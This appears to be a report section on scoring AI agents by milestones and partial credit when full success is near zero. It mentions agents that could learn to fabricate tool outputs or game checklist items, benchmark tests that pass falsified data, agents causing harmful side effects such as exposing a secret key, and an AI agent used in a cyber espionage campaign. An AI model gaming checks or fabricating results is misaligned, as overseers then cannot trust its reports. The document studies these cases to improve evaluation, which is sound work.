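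Another solution is to withhold the intermediate reward unless the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) uses this rule to train a model that searches for evidence before judging long answers. The model searched too much without the rule, and too little when only the final judgement earned a reward. But a model that almost never gets the final result right will seldom receive the intermediate reward, so the rule is of little use on the hardest tasks.

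Training on partial progress can also make agents finish more often. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on command-line tasks, with a reward of the number of checks passed at the end of each run, divided by 20. On a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share of tasks it fully solved rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Its average partial credit on Li and colleagues' long tasks rose by less, from 23.6% to 27.9%. If the model had mainly learned to collect easy checks, partial credit would probably have risen more than completion, though the two benchmarks differ too much for a close comparison.

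Yang and colleagues' training setup may explain much of the difference from the film-editing results. They counted checks once, on the final state, so the model could earn the maximum for a task only by passing every check. They also removed training tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts or weak checks. Even so, in earlier experiments with a smaller model, runs grew uncontrollably long as the model tried to pass more tests, though this didn't happen with the larger model. An earlier attempt that rewarded only complete success reached just 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used different tasks, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the partial reward contributed.

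*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that, on simulated robot tasks, adding a reward for estimated progress let a robot reach the same success rate with about 1.8 times fewer training steps and raised its final success rate. Rewards for progress can therefore speed up learning to finish tasks, but developers need to track completion separately to notice when progress and completion diverge.

Training an agent on a checklist also makes that checklist less trustworthy as a test. Qin and colleagues warn that an agent trained on theirs could learn to fabricate tool outputs or use wording that satisfies an item without doing the work. Detailed items give a developer precise feedback, but each one is also something the agent can learn to exploit. A developer who uses milestones as rewards would need different tasks and checks, kept out of training, to find out whether the agent has improved.

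## What may be concluded from a high milestone rate when success is near zero, and what should be reported with it?

When the checks are sound and the agent has used no shortcuts, a milestone rate of 52% with no finished runs is good evidence of whether the agent gets further than another agent, though that comparison still needs some care. Even then, it is not good evidence that the agent can do the parts of the task, that its unfinished work would be useful to someone, or that it can do the whole task.

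### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent gets further than another agent | Milestone rates on the same tasks, with the same checks and limits, and a gap too large for chance |
| The agent can do the parts | Pass rates for each milestone, among runs that attempted it |
| Its unfinished work is useful | A test in which someone takes over the work and saves time |
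| The agent can do the task | Finished runs |

Two robot systems in *MOST* each made 30 attempts to collect fruit from three kitchen counters and pack it in a container, and neither ever finished. Their milestones still allow a comparison. The system that kept a record of what its cameras had seen reached half of the milestones in 12 attempts, while the one without memory did so in 2. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The system with memory was also slightly ahead (68.0% against 65.9%) on a set of shorter tasks, which both systems usually finish. When no agent finishes the hard tasks, a check like this on easier ones is worth doing.

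The ranking of systems can still depend on how progress is measured. When the task was to clear up after a meal, two systems each reached a quarter of the milestones in 10 of 30 attempts. A third system did so in only 6, but it was the only one to finish the task. One success in 30 is weak evidence that it was the best of the three, but a ranking based on the first quarter of the task would have put it last.

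To claim that an agent can do the parts of a task, researchers need results for each part. An average of 52% could come from an agent that does about half of the parts reliably or from one that does every part about half the time. The number of attempts at each part also matters. In the five-run example, all three runs that attempted the fifth milestone passed it, but an agent with a true pass rate of only 37% would pass all three about one time in twenty.

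An agent may also be able to do every part of a task but not the whole task. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a cybersecurity benchmark, therefore has separate tests for single actions, for a sequence of steps along one route, and for a complete attack with several possible routes. Irregular notes that the single-action tests don't measure whether a model can put actions in order or adapt when something changes.

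Only finished runs show that an agent can do the task. A single finished run shows that success is possible, provided the final check is sound, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Finished runs are also evidence only about conditions like those of the test. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

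### Where the inference from score to competence breaks

Researchers in educational testing have long studied how to infer ability from test scores. Samuel Messick argued that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores, rather than a property of the test itself, so one test can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Michael Kane described the reasoning from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, apply these ideas to AI agents.

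For a milestone rate, the chain has three main links:

1. from what the agent did to its score
2. from its score in these runs to how it would do on similar tasks
3. from similar tasks to useful work outside the test.

An agent can pass every check without doing the task correctly. Hua and colleagues examined a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which the agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solution and three altered versions. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first record, and one scrambled every email address. All four passed all six tests. One extra check that compared the uploaded records with the originals caught all three altered scripts.

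They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them an agent could submit altered data and still pass. This doesn't show how often agents submit wrong data, but it does mean that neither full marks nor a score of five checks out of six on those tasks is evidence that the data are right.

Hua and colleagues distinguish this kind of fault from a legitimate limit on what a benchmark covers. If the task instructions or the designers' claims require something the scoring doesn't check, there is an "evaluation gap", and the designers should add the check or claim less. If only the wider job requires it, there is a "scope boundary". For example, one task in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, is to make a tool that assesses the risk of giving someone a grant. In a real office, somebody would also have to approve and file the tool. GDPval's designers never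 claimed to test that, so the scores remain valid as a measure of the tool's quality, but they aren't evidence that the agent could manage the whole process.

This distinction also applies to partial credit. A designer who describes partial credit as useful progress is claiming that someone could use the unfinished work, and the benchmark has an evaluation gap unless its scoring checks this. The check is unnecessary if the designer claims only that the milestone rate measures how far agents get.

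The third link often fails because milestones differ in how much work they take. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of AISI's ranges, reports that the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The study estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The hours are a much better measure of how much expert labour the agent could replace, although they are estimates and the steps that take an expert longest may not be the hardest for an agent.

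### Work that is useful in parts

An agent that correctly processes eight of ten invoices and then stops has a milestone rate of 80%, and an accountant has two left to do. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database has a milestone rate of 50%, but it may have done more harm than good, because the company may now have two incomplete databases.

The value of unfinished work to the person who takes it over is roughly

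time saved = time to do the whole job − (time to check + time to repair + time to finish)

Suppose each job would take a person an hour. Checking the ten invoices takes 10 minutes and processing the last two takes 12, so the agent has saved 38 minutes. With the database, the person spends 25 minutes finding out which records have moved, 15 minutes restoring the old system and an hour doing the job again, so the agent has added 40 minutes to the person's work. If the database software automatically cancelled an incomplete move, the person could start again with nothing to repair.

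Researchers could measure these times by giving some people the agent's unfinished work and asking others to start from nothing. The agents in *SWE-Residual* did worse when they inherited nearly finished work than when they started afresh. People might be better than those agents at finding inherited faults, but a high score doesn't guarantee that unfinished work will help whoever continues it.

Whoever takes over the work also needs to know what the agent did. Hua and colleagues argue that completeness depends partly on whether the next person can inspect and use the work. For example, a correct figure with no source is little use to a reviewer who has to verify it. When work is unfinished, an accurate list of what remains may be more useful than another milestone.

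Some agents also cause damage that milestone counts leave out. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes checks for harmful side effects in some of its tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that a computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, has a scoring rule that gives partial credit only where a part can count on its own. Its designers arrange the requirements of each task as a tree and mark some of them as critical. The score for each branch is:

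- 0 if any critical requirement in it is not fully met
- the average score of the non-critical requirements, if all the critical ones are met
- 1 if every requirement is critical and all are met.

In one task, an agent must find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each piece counts separately, so an agent that finds three suitable pieces and stays within the budget scores 60%. If it exceeds the budget, it scores 0. A piece must meet all its requirements to count, so a wardrobe that misses one gets no credit. An agent also gets no credit for a part that depends on one it failed. For example, if it must find a particular paper and the email address of its first author but finds the wrong paper, it gets no credit for that author's address.

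The rule brings partial credit closer to what a user could keep, but somebody still has to judge which parts are useful alone. A buyer who wants a matching set of five may have no use for three pieces. If the budget is meant to cover all five, an agent could also stay within it by finding only three expensive pieces. For the half-finished database, every requirement would be critical, so any unfinished run would score 0. That score fairly measures the run's value to the company, but a developer would still want the milestone rate to see how far the agent got.

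### Which score should come first?

Researchers who agree that partial credit and completion are both worth reporting disagree about which should be the main score. Khanal and colleagues make partial credit the main score when success is near zero. They argue that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks is "meaningfully better" than one that completes one, even though both have failed. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives almost the same reason for introducing partial credit, but keeps completion as the main score and reports partial credit beside it.

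The argument for putting partial credit first is that success rates near zero don't reliably separate weak models, which is called a floor effect. *OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks, so a success rate of 2.8% means three finished tasks and 4.6% means five. The order of the weakest models could easily change if the researchers ran them again.

Khanal and colleagues' results give some support to using partial credit as a substitute for success rate. On their longest tasks, the two scores ranked ten models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. But the models finished between 6% and 83% of their runs on those tasks, so success rate alone was enough to rank most of them. The agreement may not hold on harder tasks that no model finishes, which is where partial credit would have to replace success rate.

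Their rule also has a technical problem, because it applies when pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, is near zero. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs succeeds three times in a row only 2.7% of the time, if the runs are independent, so partial credit could become its main score even though it succeeds fairly often. The ordinary success rate would be a better trigger.

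Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue more broadly for graded scores in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, using runs from eight benchmarks. Much of their evidence concerns the opposite problem, in which most leading agents pass. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, the official contest scores separate the ten best models into three groups, but all ten tie when they are scored only on whether they beat the median human. Giving extra credit to models above the median human separates them, while giving partial credit to models below it does not.

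Giving credit below the pass mark had mixed results. It increased the number of distinguishable groups from four to five on SWE-fficiency, where agents make software run faster, but reduced it from four to three on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions.

One of their tests does resemble the floor effect. When they set the pass mark on ALE-Bench at the level of the contest winner, 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the models' ratings on the human contest scale (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.90 for a graded score from the same runs. Graded scores can therefore recover a ranking that a very high pass mark hides, at least when the task has a natural scale such as a contest score. Milestones rarely have such a scale. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0,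 a command-line benchmark, have tests that compare a measured quantity with a threshold.

Dong and colleagues would also deny credit to some failed runs, because their score has a gate that rejects unacceptable answers. They would report the share of acceptable answers first and the graded score second. If the gate required a finished task and no agent finished one, every agent would score 0, so their proposal is closer to the practice of *OSWORLD 2.0* than their general argument suggests.

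Researchers can settle much of the dispute by choosing the right unit of work. If each invoice is useful alone, each can be a separate task, and eight correct invoices out of ten is a success rate of 80%. If only the finished product is useful, as with the database, researchers should report the completion rate first, even when it is zero, because a headline score of 50% would mislead anyone deciding whether to use the agent. Khanal and colleagues recommend their partial score for tasks where partial completion is "possible and valuable". In either case, researchers should choose the main score before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their agent.

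### When zero completions look like safety

In tests of dangerous abilities, the more serious mistake is to treat zero completions as proof that a model is harmless, because an unfinished attack can still do harm. An intruder who copies a company's customer records has done serious damage even if they never take control of the network.

People can also complete what the agent leaves unfinished. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into about 30 target organisations, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). That range is Anthropic's figure for the share of work automated, not a milestone rate. But an agent that always needed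 a person for the remaining 10–20% would have a success rate of zero in a test that allowed no human help.

According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI could assist at many stages of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. Newer models have since completed entire simulated attacks, so even a correct finding that no model can finish a task may soon be out of date.

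A model that never completes an attack on its own can still increase risk by helping attackers with one step. Suppose an attack has four steps and a group of attackers passes each of them half the time, independently. The attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. If an AI model raises their pass rate on one step to 90%, the attack succeeds 11.25% of the time, nearly twice as often, even if the model doesn't help with the other three steps.

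*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses a more detailed version of this approach. It divides nine kinds of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimate these effects from benchmark scores. The results therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, but they can show an increase in risk long before any model completes an attack alone.

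Experiments with people can test whether the help is real. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't cause serious cyber harm, lists such "human uplift" experiments alongside automated tests, but notes that they are expensive and hard to do well. It also requires evidence that the testers got as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, which takes more effort when the attackers are skilled. That effort can considerably change how many steps the model completes. In AISI's study, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

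High milestone scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to leading models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks, even though such models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. The finding applies to models from mid-2025 and doesn't rule out a modest effect, but it is a good reason not to assume that every milestone a model reaches would help an attacker in practice.

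For dangerous abilities, the run that gets furthest matters more than the average run, because an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) defines a suitable measure, the highest progress in k attempts at each task, averaged over tasks. In the five-run example it is 90%, compared with a milestone rate of 52%. This measure cannot fall as k increases, so models should be compared using the same number of attempts. A safety report should also name the most harmful milestone that any run reached, since that step may come early and add little to the score.

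### A model report for the five runs

The five runs reached 9, 7, 7, 3 and 0 of ten ordered milestones. A useful report of them could begin with the following table. The runs and the two baseline results are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 of 5 runs (95% upper limit 45%) |
| Milestone completion rate | 52% (95% interval about 7% to 97%) |
| Average progress of failed runs | 52% |
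| Furthest run | 90% |
| Runs that reached at least 25% | 80% |
| Runs that reached at least 50% | 60% |
| Runs that reached at least 75% | 20% |
| Agent that does nothing | 0% |
| Script that opens the supplied files and stops | 20% |

The interval for the milestone rate is very wide because there are only five runs and they differ so much. The calculation is rough, but it shows that this agent's true average could be close to the simple script's.

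The average progress of failed runs equals the milestone rate only because every run failed. Researchers should report it as a plain average. *MOST* instead reports a "Failure Near-Success" score for each failed run:

0.5 × progress + 0.3 if progress is at least 75% + 0.2 if progress is at least 50%

The five runs would score 0.95, 0.55, 0.55, 0.15 and 0, an average of 0.44. The bonuses give more credit to runs that fail late, but with them an advance from 74% to 75% adds more than 0.3 to a run's score.

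Reporting pass rates at several thresholds is better than reporting one, for a similar reason. Chong and colleagues describe a success rate that counts a run as successful if its progress reaches a chosen threshold, and they point out that this discards all differences below the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 70% to 75% cuts the pass rate from 60% to 20%, because two runs stopped at exactly 70%. Results at 25%, 50% and 75% show that most runs got past halfway and few got much further.

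A second table gives the results for each milestone:

| Milestone | Runs that attempted it | Runs that passed it | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 60% |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

This table is the most useful part of the report for a developer. Two of the three runs that attempted the eighth milestone got no further, so that milestone is the obvious place to look first. Only one run attempted the tenth, so the final step is almost untested. Readers can also use the table to check the milestone rate, since the last column averages 52% over all ten milestones.

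The report should also state the scoring rule, the limits on time and tokens, and the number of tokens used. The number of tokens in a typical run varied by a factor of 7.3 even among leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose success rates Dong and colleagues could not tell apart.

All of these figures describe one task. A benchmark has many tasks, and researchers often run each of them several times, which creates a problem for calculating uncertainty. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. Five runs on each of 20 tasks therefore contain less information than single runs on 100 tasks. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

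1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 runs are worth about 33 independent ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, although a calculation that treated the runs as independent would give 6.

The simplest way to avoid this error is to average the runs within each task, then calculate the uncertainty from the 20 task averages. Researchers can also resample, as AISI does when it estimates the length of task that models can complete. They draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats, then draw runs at random within each chosen task and recalculate the score. After repeating this a thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two agents, they should resample the difference in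 score on each task, so that variation in difficulty between tasks largely cancels out.

Resampling doesn't work for the success rate when no run has succeeded, because every resample also contains only failures. Researchers should instead use the upper limit described earlier, and calculate it by task as well as by run. If all 100 runs fail, treating them as independent gives an upper limit of 3%. But if an agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, the 100 runs amount to only 20 observations, one per task, and the agent might always succeed at as many as 14% of similar tasks.
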